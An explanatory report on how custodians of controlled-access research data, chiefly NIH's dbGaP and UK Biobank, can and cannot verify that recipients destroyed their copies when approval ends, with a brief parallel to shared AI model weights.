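# Destroying controlled-access data when approval ends: what can be verified, and what follows for copied model weights

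## Why destruction by someone else is hard to verify

Controlled access is a way for the body that holds research data (the custodian) to share data it cannot safely publish, usually because the records describe real people. Examples include genomes, hospital histories and answers to confidential surveys. The custodian releases copies only to applicants it has approved, for a stated purpose and a fixed period. Stony Brook University's *Working with NIH Controlled-Access Data* applies the term to datasets that researchers need approval to use and that are held in repositories managed by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). When the period ends, or when the custodian withdraws permission early (revocation), the recipient has to destroy its copies. "Recipient" covers both the researcher and the institution that signs for them.

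The custodian cannot see the recipient's computers, so in most cases its only evidence of destruction is an attestation, a signed statement that no independent evidence supports. AI developers face the same difficulty when they give approved researchers a copy of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights and the model's code are enough to run the model.

### One project, from application to expiry

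Suppose a geneticist wants to study inherited kidney disease, and a custodian holds the genomes of 5,000 patients. Her application states what she will do with the data, and an official at her university countersigns it. When the application is to NIH, both also confirm that they will follow the agency's security practices, according to the University of Kentucky's *QA from NIH Security Best Practices for Users of Genomic Controlled Access* (2025). The agreement has an end date and a clause on destroying the data. She downloads the files to a university server, and her group works on them for three years. When the approval lapses, the custodian writes to ask her to destroy the data and confirm that she has.

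By now there are many copies. People made some of them on purpose, and software made the rest without anyone deciding anything:

- The server's backup system copied the download on the first night. It keeps old versions for as long as the IT department's schedule dictates.
- The group ran its analysis on a virtual machine, and each snapshot of that machine (a frozen image for recovery after a fault) has the data inside it.
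- A doctoral student put a subset on a laptop, then on a USB stick when the laptop began to fail. The laptop is in a cupboard.
- Someone emailed a table of genotypes to a co-author. It sits in a sent folder, an inbox and a downloads folder, two of them at another university.
- A shared folder synchronised itself to a cloud service, which holds replicas, previous versions and deleted items.
- The group's working files, filtered and merged and reformatted, have names that do not mention the original dataset. These are derived material: anything made from the data that may still carry information from it.

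*Confirming data destruction in AMS*, a guide for users of the British health database UK Biobank, tells researchers to check most of these places.

New copies tend to appear when a project changes. Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data* tells researchers to reconsider their obligations when they add staff or collaborators, move data to different storage, or change institutions, and any of these changes can involve copying the data. The custodian sees little of this copying. According to the University of Kentucky document, NIH records the lead researcher's name, the institution and the research use statement, but applies no identifier to track users once they have access. A lead researcher who changes jobs must apply again from the new institution and complete close-out, the procedure that ends an approved project, at the old one. Close-out then happens just as the person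 who best knows where the files went is leaving.

A university can leave fewer places to search for copies when approval ends by restricting where researchers use the data, provided that nobody bypasses the restrictions. Under Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets*, researchers work with such data in two approved computing environments, which they can reach only from university-managed devices, not personal laptops.

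### Three claims about deletion

A recipient that writes that the data are gone could mean that it has sanitised a particular device, that it has destroyed every copy it knows of, or that no copy exists anywhere. A custodian with good evidence for one of these claims can easily mistake it for evidence of another.

Sanitising a storage device means treating it so that nobody can feasibly recover the data on it. The usual American reference is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-88. The current revision, released in September 2025, replaced a 2014 edition. It sorts sanitisation methods by how much effort an adversary would need to recover the data.

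*Clear* means overwriting every location the user can address, or resetting the device to its factory state where overwriting is impossible. It protects against attempts to read the data back through the ordinary interface. On modern drives, it can miss a lot of the storage. For example, the user of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage may be able to address only 900 GB, but their data can end up anywhere in the full 1,024. Flash memory also moves data between cells to spread wear, so an overwrite may never reach the cell that held the original.

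*Purge* makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but may leave the device reusable. Methods include dedicated commands built into the drive and, for some magnetic media, strong magnetic fields. Another method is to erase the key to encrypted data, which may be the only workable option for cloud storage.

*Destroy* meets the same laboratory standard and also leaves the device unable to store anything again. Burning and melting qualify. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts readable. Chandramouli and Hibbard now advise against shredding and pulverising electronic media for all but the least sensitive data, because storage has become so dense that a small fragment holds a lot of data.

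After sanitisation, someone fills in a certificate for each device, recording the manufacturer, model and serial number, the type of media and where it came from, the method and technique, the tool and its version, and how the result was checked. The person responsible for the check adds their name, position, contact details and signature, with the date and place. For clear and most forms of purge, the check involves only reading the tool's completion status and looking for errors, and the guidance does not ask anyone to sample the drive's contents unless the organisation requires it. Users may also be unable to find out how a manufacturer has implemented a sanitise command. DT Asia (2021), a technology vendor summarising a separate NIST catalogue of security controls, describes a further safeguard in which two people perform the wipe together to protect against mistakes and false claims,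 and the organisation rotates the duty to make collusion harder. With all this in place, the first claim can be quite secure, and a custodian that doubted it could ask for the drive.

To support the second claim, a recipient needs an inventory, and the NIST guidance helps much less with that. Chandramouli and Hibbard presume that an organisation already knows where its sensitive information is. They call identifying it critical but leave it outside their scope, warning that an organisation that skips this step will likely lose control of some media. They add that if device tracking has broken down, the sanitisation records show only that particular media went through the process. Certificates for the geneticist's server and three laptops are therefore evidence about those four machines but not about the USB stick. The form also doesn't prompt anyone to think of backups, because the 2025 sample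 certificate drops the 2014 version's fields for whether the data had a backup and where, according to *What is a Certificate of Destruction?*, a page from BitRaser, which makes erasure software.

The best available evidence for the second claim is therefore a file that the recipient builds up during the project. It would contain a list of every place the data went, a certificate or deletion record for each, and a statement from every collaborator who received anything. RDMkit's *Data deletion*, guidance for managers of life-science data, recommends logs that show who deleted the data, when and why. Everything in the file comes from the recipient, whose conduct is in question. The custodian or a third party can test it with an audit, examining the recipient's systems for places that the list omits.

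Even a perfect file does not establish the third claim. An auditor could inspect a hundred known devices, find nothing, and still miss a copy on a forgotten USB stick, which would make the claim false. Finding nothing in the places where a stray copy would most probably be does make one less likely, but how much less depends on the share of those places searched, and nobody can count the ones the auditor missed. A recipient who wants to keep the data can also make an extra copy beforehand and surrender everything else. For this reason, *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022), a cryptography paper, has to assume an honest data holder, and *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) mentions proofs of deletion only for special settings, such as a known limit on the holder's storage.

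Some custodians do not ask for the third claim. The International Cancer Genome Consortium's security rules, ICGC (2021), require destruction once access ends. But they let an institution keep encrypted copies of the minimum data its retention policy requires, along with any data on temporary backup media, so a recipient can comply fully while copies remain.

### Why copies survive

A recipient may have forgotten a copy, may be unable to delete it, or may be lying about it. These cases need very different remedies, but they look alike from outside because in each one the custodian has a request on file and a copy still exists somewhere.

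Google's failure to delete all of its Street View data looks like a case of forgetting, although Google had gathered the data itself and was answering to a regulator. Until May 2010, the cars that mapped Wi-Fi networks also recorded "payload" data, the content that people were sending over those networks. Google signed an undertaking to the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, in November 2010, and the deletion was due that December, according to the ICO statement in SCL's *Google’s Street View and the ICO* (2012). In July 2012 Google wrote to the ICO that it still held some of the data. EDRi's *Google still holds data unlawfully obtained by StreetView* (2012) reported that staff had found it by manually inspecting and re-scanning thousands of disks. Data from at least ten other countries had survived too. A large and technically able company, under a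 signed promise to a regulator, had therefore missed disks in its own inventory for nineteen months, and the ICO learned of it because Google wrote in. Stricter wording in the undertaking would probably not have helped.

A physical search, a record of copies that starts on the day of the download, and a standing duty to report any copies found later help guard against forgetting. The ICO imposed such a duty on Google in June 2013, in an enforcement notice that gave the company 35 days to delete the remaining data and required it to report any further disks immediately, according to Wired-Gov's *Further action for Google over Wi-Fi data collection* (2013).

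Recipients may be unable to delete data for other reasons. An institution's retention policy may require it to keep the data behind a published result for some years. A legal hold, an instruction to preserve material for a lawsuit or an investigation, overrides an ordinary request to delete. Some backup systems cannot remove a single file from an archive. Inside Privacy's *Google Contacts ICO Stating That It Still Holds Some Street View Payload* describes something close to a legal hold. Google wanted to delete the data it had found, but the ICO told it to keep the UK data securely so that the regulator could examine them. A recipient in this position needs a way to declare the copy and state why it is being kept, who can read it and when it will be deleted. UK Biobank tells researchers to take advice in such cases and not to certify destruction until they have dealt with the remaining copies.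 This is sound advice, but if recipients can only sign the custodian's form or not reply, the custodian cannot distinguish an honest recipient under a legal hold from one who ignores its letters.

Checklists and exception forms don't stop a recipient who is willing to lie on them. A custodian can counter lying with audits and penalties large enough to deter it, and a colleague or former employee may report it. Instead of giving recipients a copy, the custodian can also have them work on an analysis platform, a computing environment run for the custodian.

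### How much a custodian learns from a signature

A calculation with assumed figures shows how much evidence a signed attestation provides when nothing else backs it. Suppose approval has ended for 1,000 recipients, of whom 90% delete everything and 10% still have at least one copy, for whatever reason. Of those who deleted everything, 95% return the attestation; the other 5% are busy, have moved, or never saw the email. Of those who still have a copy, 80% sign.

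| | Signed | Did not sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted everything | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Still have a copy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

Before looking at any paperwork, the custodian should put the chance that a given recipient still has a copy at 10%. Out of 1,000 such recipients, 80 of the 935 who sign would still have a copy (about 8.6%), as would 20 of the 65 who don't (about 31%). A signature therefore lowers the estimate by less than one and a half percentage points, while a missing signature roughly triples it. This is because recipients who deleted everything are only about 1.2 times as likely to sign as those who did not (95% against 80%), but recipients with a surviving copy are four times as likely to fail to sign (20% against 5%).

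It makes sense for a custodian to follow up with the non-signers first, since nearly one in three of them still has a copy. But this will reach only 20 of the 100 recipients with surviving copies, because the other 80 have returned signed forms.

The result depends most on the assumption that 80% of recipients with a surviving copy sign, and that rate depends on why copies survive. Suppose that of the 100 recipients who still have a copy, 60 have forgotten it, 20 are lying and 20 are unable to delete it. The forgetful recipients sign at the same 95% rate as everyone else who believes the data is gone, which gives 57 signatures. All 20 liars sign. If 3 of those who cannot delete their copy also sign, the total is 80. If every surviving copy had been forgotten, recipients with and without a copy would sign at the same rate, and a signature would leave the custodian's estimate of the risk at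 10%. If only 20% of recipients with a surviving copy signed, because most of them knew about it and were honest, the risk would fall to about 2.3% among signers and rise to 64% among non-signers.

The analysis above treats the form only as a measurement. A form that takes the recipient through servers, snapshots, mailboxes and old laptops one at a time may also lead someone to find an old laptop and wipe it. That would lower the 10% itself, which reading signatures more carefully cannot do.

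## dbGaP: closing a project and withdrawing access

NIH manages researchers' access to its human genomic data through the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds participants' DNA data, traits and health information. NIH publishes the contract that recipients accept, the instructions for its forms and a list of past incidents, so an outsider can follow the process from the application to the statement that the data have been destroyed. In April 2025, after years of approving downloads in six countries, NIH ended access for every institution in them at once.

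### From request to download

dbGaP's instructions restrict applications to tenure-track professors, senior scientists and their equivalents. The investigator chooses datasets, each covering participants who consented to the same uses, and describes the proposed research in up to 2,000 characters. The application also names colleagues at the same institution, an IT director, and a signing official, who has the authority to bind the institution legally. Collaborators elsewhere must apply separately. The investigator and then the signing official sign by ticking boxes. One of NIH's Data Access Committees checks that the research fits what participants agreed to, which takes two weeks on average, and the investigator can then download the files.

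The Data Use Certification Agreement is the contract between the investigator, the institution and NIH. Under the current text, which NIH introduced on 25 January 2025, access lasts one year from approval, and the investigator must submit either a renewal or a close-out before the year ends. The agreement sets no limit on the number of renewals, and dbGaP does not let an investigator remove a dataset from a project once a committee has approved it. The geneticist with the kidney genomes could therefore finish using them in her first year but keep renewing the project to use another dataset. She might not have to confirm that the genomes were destroyed until a decade later, long after the student who put a subset on a laptop had left.

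### What close-out requires

At close-out, the recipient must destroy "all copies, versions, and Data Derivatives" of the data it downloaded. This includes data on local servers and other hardware and, if the project used cloud computing, in the provider's storage, machine images and databases. NIH's two examples of data derivatives are imputed datasets, in which software has filled in unmeasured genotypes, and single nucleotide polymorphisms, the single-letter differences in DNA between people.

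The line between a derivative and a result is less clear. NIH encourages recipients to publish, so papers and their findings remain after close-out. But the agreement has no rule for the many files in between, such as a table of how common each variant is in the kidney patients. NIH can designate further material as a derivative, and it has a separate rule on generative AI models.

A recipient may keep only encrypted copies of the minimum data it needs to comply with the law, its institution's retention policy, a journal's policy or the expectation that others can check published results. Before January 2025, the exception did not mention encryption or a minimum. The agreement has no separate exception for backups, unlike the cancer consortium's rules on temporary backup media, so a recipient must destroy backup copies unless one of these grounds covers them.

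The recipient may use retained data only to support the findings of the approved project. A new question requires a new application, even if it falls within the scope of the old one. Until the recipient destroys the data, it must protect them, not pass them on, and report incidents. The agreement sets no deadline for destruction, so an institution whose policy is to keep research data indefinitely could apparently keep an encrypted copy for that long and still comply.

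As the agreement is worded, the duty to report incidents continues after termination if a recipient has kept data for one of the permitted purposes. The agreement doesn't spell out what a recipient must do if it certified complete destruction and later finds a forgotten copy, such as one on a USB stick. Most universities would probably tell NIH anyway. The UK regulator's order to Google handled this better because it explicitly required Google to report any further disks.

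As for timing, the investigator must submit the close-out form before the year expires, and destruction is due "upon" close-out.

Most of the form is about the research. The investigator reports progress, presentations, publications and any intellectual property, gives information on data security, and selects a reason for closing. On the final page, the investigator ticks "I Agree" beneath a statement of the duty to destroy the data. The signing official must then confirm the destruction and ensure that any retained data are encrypted, properly stored and eventually deleted. A Data Access Committee gives final approval. dbGaP's instructions do not mention a list of devices, a deletion log or a sanitisation certificate.

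In a submission justifying the forms to federal reviewers, NIH (2022) described the signing official's confirmation as "the oversight mechanism" for destruction. But signing officials typically work in an office that administers research grants. They may never have seen the server and will often have to take the investigator's word. The IT director, whom NIH expects to have the expertise and authority to enforce its security rules, does not sign anything in the close-out procedure. NIH estimated that each renewal or close-out form takes the investigator an hour and the signing official another hour, and it expected 39,000 of these forms a year. An hour is reasonable for filling in the form, but it would not be enough to search the mailboxes, snapshots and old laptops of a three-year project.

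The committee can compare a close-out report with the group's publications to see whether the research stayed within its approved purpose, but it has no comparable record to check whether the group deleted the data.

The NIDDK Central Repository, another NIH archive, holds data on diabetes, digestive and kidney diseases and uses a dedicated certificate of destruction. The investigator and institution certify that they have destroyed all data and copies, including portable discs and printouts. The more specific wording may remind someone of a copy they had forgotten, but they are still attesting to the destruction themselves.

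### When a project lapses

dbGaP sends automatic reminders 30 and 14 days before an approval expires. If the investigator submits neither a renewal nor a close-out, dbGaP suspends the account 42 days after the project's expiry date. NIH may also end all of the investigator's current access and bar the whole team, collaborators included, from making new requests for a time. Overdue annual reports are the most common reason for suspension, according to dbGaP, so this is a familiar event and seldom a sign of anything sinister.

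A suspended investigator can still log in and read everything in the account. The suspension blocks new requests and downloads but does not affect files already on the university's server. NIH cannot use the encryption on those files to lock them either. dbGaP supplies a decryption key for each project, and if the investigator later resets the password, the old key still opens packages created before the reset.

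The pressure NIH can apply therefore depends on whether the recipient wants more data. A genetics department that relies on dbGaP will want to clear a suspension quickly. Under the agreement, repeated violations or a failure to respond may also lead to measures against the institution. Someone who has retired, left research or already downloaded everything of interest loses very little from a suspension, and is also less likely to be keeping track of old files.

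An investigator who still has copies can also avoid the destruction question by renewing. Renewal is often legitimate, and better than a false statement, but NIH then learns nothing about the copies for another year.

### The security attestation of January 2025

Since 25 January 2025 applicants have also had to attest that they will protect the data to the standard of NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for sensitive government information on non-federal systems. *Modification of Original dbGaP Authorized Access Forms* (Currie, 2025), a memo from NIH to the White House budget office, gives the wording. The investigator ticks a box attesting that the data "will be secured, at a minimum" to that standard or an equivalent international one. The signing official ticks another for every institutional, cloud or third-party system "used for data analysis and/or storage". Previously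 the official certified that the institution's own security policies were sufficient, and the institution decided what counted as sufficient.

Both statements are promises about how computers will protect the data during the project. NIH collects them with the application, and the signing official repeats the promise at renewal. The memo does not change the close-out form. SP 800-171 requires sanitising storage media before disposal or reuse, so a compliant university should not throw out a readable disk. But a university can meet the standard on its research servers without knowing that someone emailed a genotype table to a co-author.

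The attestation may help with destruction indirectly if it leads universities to confine the data to a few approved systems, as Virginia Tech does. But NIH does not routinely check how recipients store the data. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that NIH checked whether recipients encrypted data or restricted physical access to servers only after it had reason to suspect an incident.

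### What NIH's incident records contain

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes 38 cases between 2007 and 1 July 2018, by which time NIH had approved 42,292 data access requests. NIH sorted the cases into four groups. The last two columns below count the outcomes in NIH's case descriptions.

| Group | Cases | NIH confirmed destruction of data | Suspensions for a fixed term |
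|---|---|---|---|
| Data submission | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Research or data access | 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Data security | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Publication embargo | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 38 | 21 | 14 |

Most of the submission cases were mistakes by the people who deposited data. One investigator, for example, uploaded records from 77 participants who had not consented to broad sharing. In seven of the research and access cases, recipients did research that NIH had not approved. In others, recipients emailed unencrypted data, posted participants' details on a public website, or gave data to a journal's editors for peer review. NIH was at least partly responsible for about a third of all 38 cases, in which software released the wrong dataset, staff swapped the labels on two sets of restrictions, or a committee approved a request it should have refused.

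NIH usually penalized violations by suspending access for one to six months. It imposed six-month suspensions in three cases for publishing before an embargo expired, and a one-month suspension for emailing unencrypted genomic data to other approved users.

None of the 38 cases concerns a recipient who kept data after approval expired. In the closest case, a researcher moved to a new institution and downloaded data there without a new application. NIH had the data destroyed, allowed a new application and gave a warning. The download left a record at NIH, but if the researcher had brought the old files over on a disk, NIH would have had no record of it.

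The summary explains how the problem was discovered in only ten of the 38 cases. In five, the recipient or a member of the recipient's team discovered or reported it. In three, the depositor noticed it. NIH found the other two, one through an audit of dbGaP's files. The summary does not attribute any case to an inspection of a recipient's computers.

NIH recorded 38 cases in 42,292 approvals, about one in 1,100, but this count includes only cases that someone noticed, so it does not show that recipients nearly always comply. The figure is least reliable for data kept past expiry, because a copy on a forgotten disk produces no publication, download or complaint. It also compares cases with approvals, and one case could involve dozens of recipients.

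The recalls are more informative about destruction. When NIH discovered that it had distributed data it should not have, it asked everyone who had downloaded them to destroy their copies and any resulting analyses. It asked 64 approved users to do this after data from the 77 non-consenting participants were uploaded, and 49 users when a dataset turned out to include someone who had withdrawn from the study. NIH recorded that it had confirmed that all of them complied.

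This was a good response rate, no doubt partly because these users had live accounts and did not want to lose them. The summary does not describe how NIH confirmed compliance. If NIH did so by asking the users, anyone who had forgotten a copy would also have confirmed. NIH could be confident that 64 groups had received the message and acted on it, but much less confident that no backup at any of the 64 institutions still held the data.

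GAO reported that NIH confirmed another 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024, 36 of which involved restricted data. Ten were failures to cite the NIH database in a publication, which GAO did not regard as a data management or security violation. Seven involved research outside the approved request, and seven were security breaches, such as compromised servers. There were three cases each of research that broke limits on secondary use, access by unapproved people, and failure to remove identifiers. Again, no category covers data kept past expiry, although the seven violations that GAO classed as "other" could conceivably include such a case. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases and was often lenient with researchers who reported themselves and fixed the problem quickly. That leniency seems wise, because NIH relies heavily on recipients to come forward. According to GAO, violations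 were detected through committees' reviews of renewal and close-out requests, researchers' own reports, and whistleblowers.

NIH officials told GAO that comprehensive checks would be difficult because of the volume of research. This is a fair point, since NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted data in fiscal year 2023. GAO still recommended procedures to monitor compliance proactively and warned that NIH might be missing violations that nobody reported.

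By 2026, GAO had closed the recommendation as implemented, relying on standards that NIH (2025) issued in September 2025 for its controlled-access repositories. The last requirements took effect on 25 February 2026. The standards include logging, auditing and stronger identity checks, and NIH plans to use the audit trail to investigate incidents. Logs should make it easier to establish who downloaded which files, which would be a useful starting list for close-out. They are much less likely to record what happened after the files reached a university's network, so a custodian with excellent logs could still rely on a tick-box to confirm destruction.

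NIH's *All of Us* programme, which is collecting health data from at least a million Americans, avoids much of the difficulty by having researchers work on an analysis platform. NIH told GAO that the programme also carries out random compliance audits and receives automatic alerts when someone moves a large amount of data. But HHS OIG, the inspector general's office for NIH's parent department, found that NIH had not ensured that the platform's operator limited users' access as programme policy required. According to DHInsights, a digital health publication, the auditors were able to start a forbidden download of participant-level data by ticking a box to confirm that they understood the rule.

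### The April 2025 bar on six countries

On 2 April 2025 NIH announced that, from 4 April, it would prohibit access to its controlled-access repositories "and associated data" by institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. NIH cited national security directives on Americans' sensitive data, and the ban was unrelated to misconduct by particular recipients. NIH officials had told GAO that none of the 40 recent violations involved these countries.

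A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that NIH was also "ending any remaining ongoing projects" (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). That made it a mass revocation, probably a large one. GAO reported that researchers in the listed countries, nearly all of them in China, made about 7% of requests in fiscal year 2023, and that NIH approved around 78%. That is roughly 3,300 requests and 2,600 approvals in one year. The number of institutions would be smaller, since a single project can include many requests, and some recipients may never have downloaded the data.

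NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), the notice that imposed the bar, addresses access but does not mention copies already downloaded. It sets no deadline for destroying them and requires no certificate of destruction. NIH may have sent more detailed instructions to individual recipients.

Any duty to destroy the data must therefore come from the agreement, which probably imposes one. NIH defines close-out as terminating a project and confirming that the data have been destroyed, when the research is "completed and/or discontinued". A project that NIH has ended is discontinued, so the recipient should close it out and destroy the data.

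Since January 2025, the agreement has allowed NIH to terminate at any time and for any reason, with written notice. The previous version tied termination to a recipient's failure to follow NIH's policies or terms. Most of the affected projects had probably last been approved under that version, because approvals run for a year and the new text was only ten weeks old when NIH issued the notice. The previous version also had the looser exception for retained data, so a Chinese university with a policy of keeping the data behind published papers could argue that the agreement entitled it to do so. The notice barred the university from access to "associated data" and did not resolve this conflict.

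Enforcement was a bigger problem. NIH could and did switch off accounts. *Fierce Biotech* cited a Chinese news report that scientists in China could no longer log in to SEER, a US cancer statistics database, from 4 April. Researchers in mainland China had published 1,566 papers using SEER between 1999 and August 2020. But blocking logins does not delete data already copied to servers in China. The agreement allows NIH to investigate security incidents only as far as the law permits, and in practice an investigation in China would need the cooperation of the institution and perhaps of the government.

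NIH had also used up its main sanction. A recipient normally has a reason to complete close-out, because failing to do so puts future access at risk. After 4 April, an institution in a listed country had lost that access whether or not it destroyed its copies. Some will have complied because they had promised to, because they wanted to protect their reputation with American colleagues, or because they hoped NIH would one day lift the bar. NIH can't do much to strengthen these motives. Revoking access for a whole country removes the incentive of future access when the custodian most wants the copies destroyed.

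American law offers limited help. Executive Order 14117, the directive behind NIH's bar, called for rules on what American people and organisations may do with sensitive data. Such rules can deter an American from sending a file to Beijing but do little about a file already there. The Justice Department's rule under the order was also narrower than NIH's bar. According to *Fierce Biotech*, the department said in January 2025 that an American researcher could share data with a colleague in a listed country as long as there was no sale, licence or similar commercial transaction.

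NIH did not answer *Fierce Biotech*'s questions about whether American scientists could keep working with affected colleagues on these data. The agreement seems to settle part of this, since outside collaborators need their own NIH approval and recipients may not pass data or derivatives to anyone without one unless NIH permits it in writing. An American group that kept sending individual-level data to a partner in China would therefore risk having NIH withdraw its own access.

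A year earlier, in April 2024, NIH had limited the number of copies by telling its committees to reject new requests from the listed countries, though it continued to consider renewals. GAO recorded several reasons, including the work of vetting some 2,500 requests a year and doubts about whether applicants could meet NIH's terms. Officials also foresaw that NIH might later have to withdraw access it had already granted, and they wanted to avoid disrupting research. NIH can prevent a new copy by refusing a request, which doesn't require anyone else's cooperation. The renewals it kept approving left existing copies in use for up to another year.

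### The proposed policy for all of NIH

In December 2025 NIH proposed a Controlled-Access Data Policy to cover human data from all the research it supports. The proposal (Federal Register, 2025) lists eleven types of data that researchers would have to protect, including genomes, personal health data, precise locations and images of the face or head. Researchers could share these only under controlled access, with narrow exceptions.

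Repositories on NIH's list would comply by following the September 2025 standards. Others would need at least to review requests before granting access, authenticate the people making them, restrict sharing with the listed countries, and use security standards such as SP 800-171. The proposal has no rules on close-out or evidence of destruction, no audit programme for recipients and no scale of sanctions. Its closest provision on destruction is a general requirement to protect the data "throughout the data lifecycle". The proposal cites GAO's recommendation on monitoring researchers as one of its reasons, but leaves the monitoring to other NIH policies.

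One passage describes deletion that doesn't depend on the recipient. Researchers can upload genotypes to approved servers, which fill in missing values by comparing the genotypes with a reference panel of other people's genomes. The server encrypts the results and deletes the uploaded data after seven days. NIH asked for comments on whether approved users should be allowed to run such servers, provided that NIH or another federal agency funds or operates them. The operator controls the machine and can delete data on a schedule, but it still has to trust researchers to look after the results they take away.

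NIH's announcement (NIH, 2025) gave 4 March 2026 as the deadline for comments on its proposed policy, but the Federal Register notice gave 18 March. NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy by early December 2026. If it adopts the text as proposed, more kinds of data will come under controlled access, and more recipients will have copies to destroy when their approval ends. dbGaP's procedure may also spread, since NIH reports that some of its repositories for non-genomic data now use dbGaP's system to grant access.

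## UK Biobank: declarations of destruction and the institutions that did not return them

UK Biobank asks recipients far more specific questions about destruction than NIH does, and it has published an estimate of how many institutions have not answered them. The charity holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on about 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. From 2012 it let approved researchers around the world download the data, with identifying details removed. In 2021 it opened an analysis platform to all of them, mainly because whole genome sequences were too large to send out, but researchers could still download other data until mid-2024. By then tens of thousands of researchers had received copies.

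In April 2026 UK Biobank learned that someone was offering its data for sale on a Chinese website. It closed its data platform and set up an Oversight Committee. The sellers had apparently taken the data from the platform, but the committee's June report, UK Biobank (2026), also covers older downloads. Most of the committee's members already sat on other UK Biobank committees, so the report is largely the organisation's account of itself. However, its deletion figures are unflattering, so there is little reason to think the committee made them look better than they were.

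### What the agreement requires

UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) is a contract with the researcher's institution. The principal investigator, who leads the project, signs only to acknowledge having read and understood it. The earlier *Material Transfer Agreement for data and/or samples* (2012) also made the investigator a party, so the terms that govern an old download depend on when the institution signed. Each collaborating institution signs its own agreement, and the lead institution is not responsible for its collaborators' conduct. If the geneticist with the kidney genomes had partners at two other universities, UK Biobank would need three confirmations of destruction.

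The agreement's standard term is three years. An institution can apply to extend it by up to three years at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. When the term expires, or when UK Biobank terminates early, the institution must "destroy the Materials or otherwise render them permanently inaccessible" and confirm in writing that it has done so. The agreement gives no deadline. Unlike dbGaP, it makes no exception for institutional retention policies, so a university whose rules require it to keep the data behind a published paper faces a conflict between those rules and the contract. The words "permanently inaccessible" may allow a university to destroy the key to an encrypted backup that it cannot edit.

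The agreement is less clear about derived material. It exempts "Results Data", meaning the data and methods behind the findings, and "Other Data", meaning everything else the institution generated. Suppose the geneticist has filtered and merged her files into a new table with one row per patient. The table could be exempt because she generated it, but the agreement also requires the destruction of participant-level data, which it defines to include data that the institution generated. She probably must destroy the table, because it still holds individual patients' records. A recipient could conclude otherwise in good faith, though this would be harder under dbGaP's agreement, which explicitly names data derivatives.

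A security annex requires each institution to keep an "information asset register" so that it can remove all UK Biobank data on request or when the agreement ends. A group that maintained the register from the first download would have the list of copies that is usually missing at close-out. However, UK Biobank does not collect the register. The annual report template in the agreement covers collaborators, affiliated companies, outside data processors, progress and publications, and ends with a box in which the investigator confirms compliance, but it has no question about where the data are stored. UK Biobank may therefore first learn the storage locations from the destruction form, several years after the download.

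UK Biobank can terminate the agreement immediately if a recipient uses the data for another purpose or passes them on, and can demand their return or destruction. It must give the institution ten days to fix any other material breach that can be fixed. It can then bar the investigator and everyone else at the institution indefinitely, and inform funders and regulators. The financial threat is weaker because the agreement caps an institution's liability at the project's access charges, except for certain breaches such as unauthorised sharing or a security incident that the institution caused. Failing to return a confirmation of destruction would probably fall under the cap, though UK Biobank could argue that keeping the data also breaches the data protection clause, which is exempt from the cap.

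The audit clause survives the end of the agreement, so UK Biobank can still look for copies that should no longer exist. But it can do so only when it reasonably believes that a data security incident "or other serious incident" has occurred, and no more than once a year. In its report, the Oversight Committee says the agreement allows audits of deletion. For institutions on the 2022 terms, this is more debatable than the report suggests. The agreement defines a data security incident as destruction, loss, alteration, disclosure or access that should not have happened, which does not cover a missing form. UK Biobank could argue that a long failure to confirm deletion is a serious incident, a term the agreement does not define. A university's lawyers could dispute that, but its researchers would be waiting for access in the meantime.

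### What the form asks

The 2022 agreement asks for confirmation by email. UK Biobank now uses an online form in its Access Management System, the website where researchers apply for data and manage their projects. The procedure has four steps:

1. The investigator opens "Data Destruction Confirmation" under the project's Admin tab.
2. For each type of location, the investigator answers yes or no to whether UK Biobank data was ever stored there. The types include servers, email and SharePoint, devices, virtual machines, cloud storage, mobile devices and removable media.
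3. For each yes, the investigator picks a deletion method from a menu.
4. The investigator certifies the result. If every answer was no, this means confirming that nobody downloaded data or stored it in those places. Otherwise it means confirming that the institution has securely destroyed all data and backups, wiped any hardware before disposing of it, and complied with the agreement.

Only the principal investigator or a lead collaborator (the head of the team at a partner institution) can submit the form for their institution. Projects that continue on the platform also submit it when they give up their downloads, so submitting it does not necessarily close a project.

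This is clearly better than dbGaP's single tick-box at prompting investigators' memory, but some of the suggested methods could leave data behind. UK Biobank's *Closing your project* recommends overwriting tools for servers. For both hard disks and solid-state drives, it offers DBAN, another overwriting tool, or the manufacturer's erase command. According to the NIST guidance, overwriting can miss storage cells on flash-based drives. For email and cloud storage, the suggested methods include retention and lifecycle policies, which delete items after a set period. An investigator who set a 90-day policy and signed the form the same afternoon would be certifying destruction three months before it happened. These faults are fairly small, because someone has at least found the copy and tried to delete it.

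The larger weakness is that neither of UK Biobank's guides to the form includes a step for uploading evidence. The investigator does not have to supply a sanitisation certificate, a deletion log, serial numbers, the asset register, or a statement from the IT department or from colleagues who held copies. UK Biobank tells investigators to work with their IT team and to keep an internal record of the destruction "for audit purposes", so any evidence stays with the recipient unless UK Biobank audits. The form, as the guides describe it, also takes only one answer for each type of location, so an auditor could not tell from a yes for devices how many machines to look for.

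The person certifying may not know either. The agreement lets an institution replace its principal investigator at any time by written notice, which is sensible when people retire or move. The replacement may then have to account for files that a predecessor's students copied years earlier, and could in good faith answer no in every row of the form. UK Biobank knows which projects received downloads, so it should be able to catch the most obvious such errors by questioning any form from those projects with no in every row.

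### How many confirmations are missing

The Oversight Committee's report gives these approximate figures:

| What UK Biobank counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects that received downloads between 2012 and mid-2024 | over 4,000 |
| Projects still running with downloaded data in mid-2024 | 3,000 |
| Projects with downloaded data in April 2026 that had yet to end, the last by April 2027 | 1,200 |
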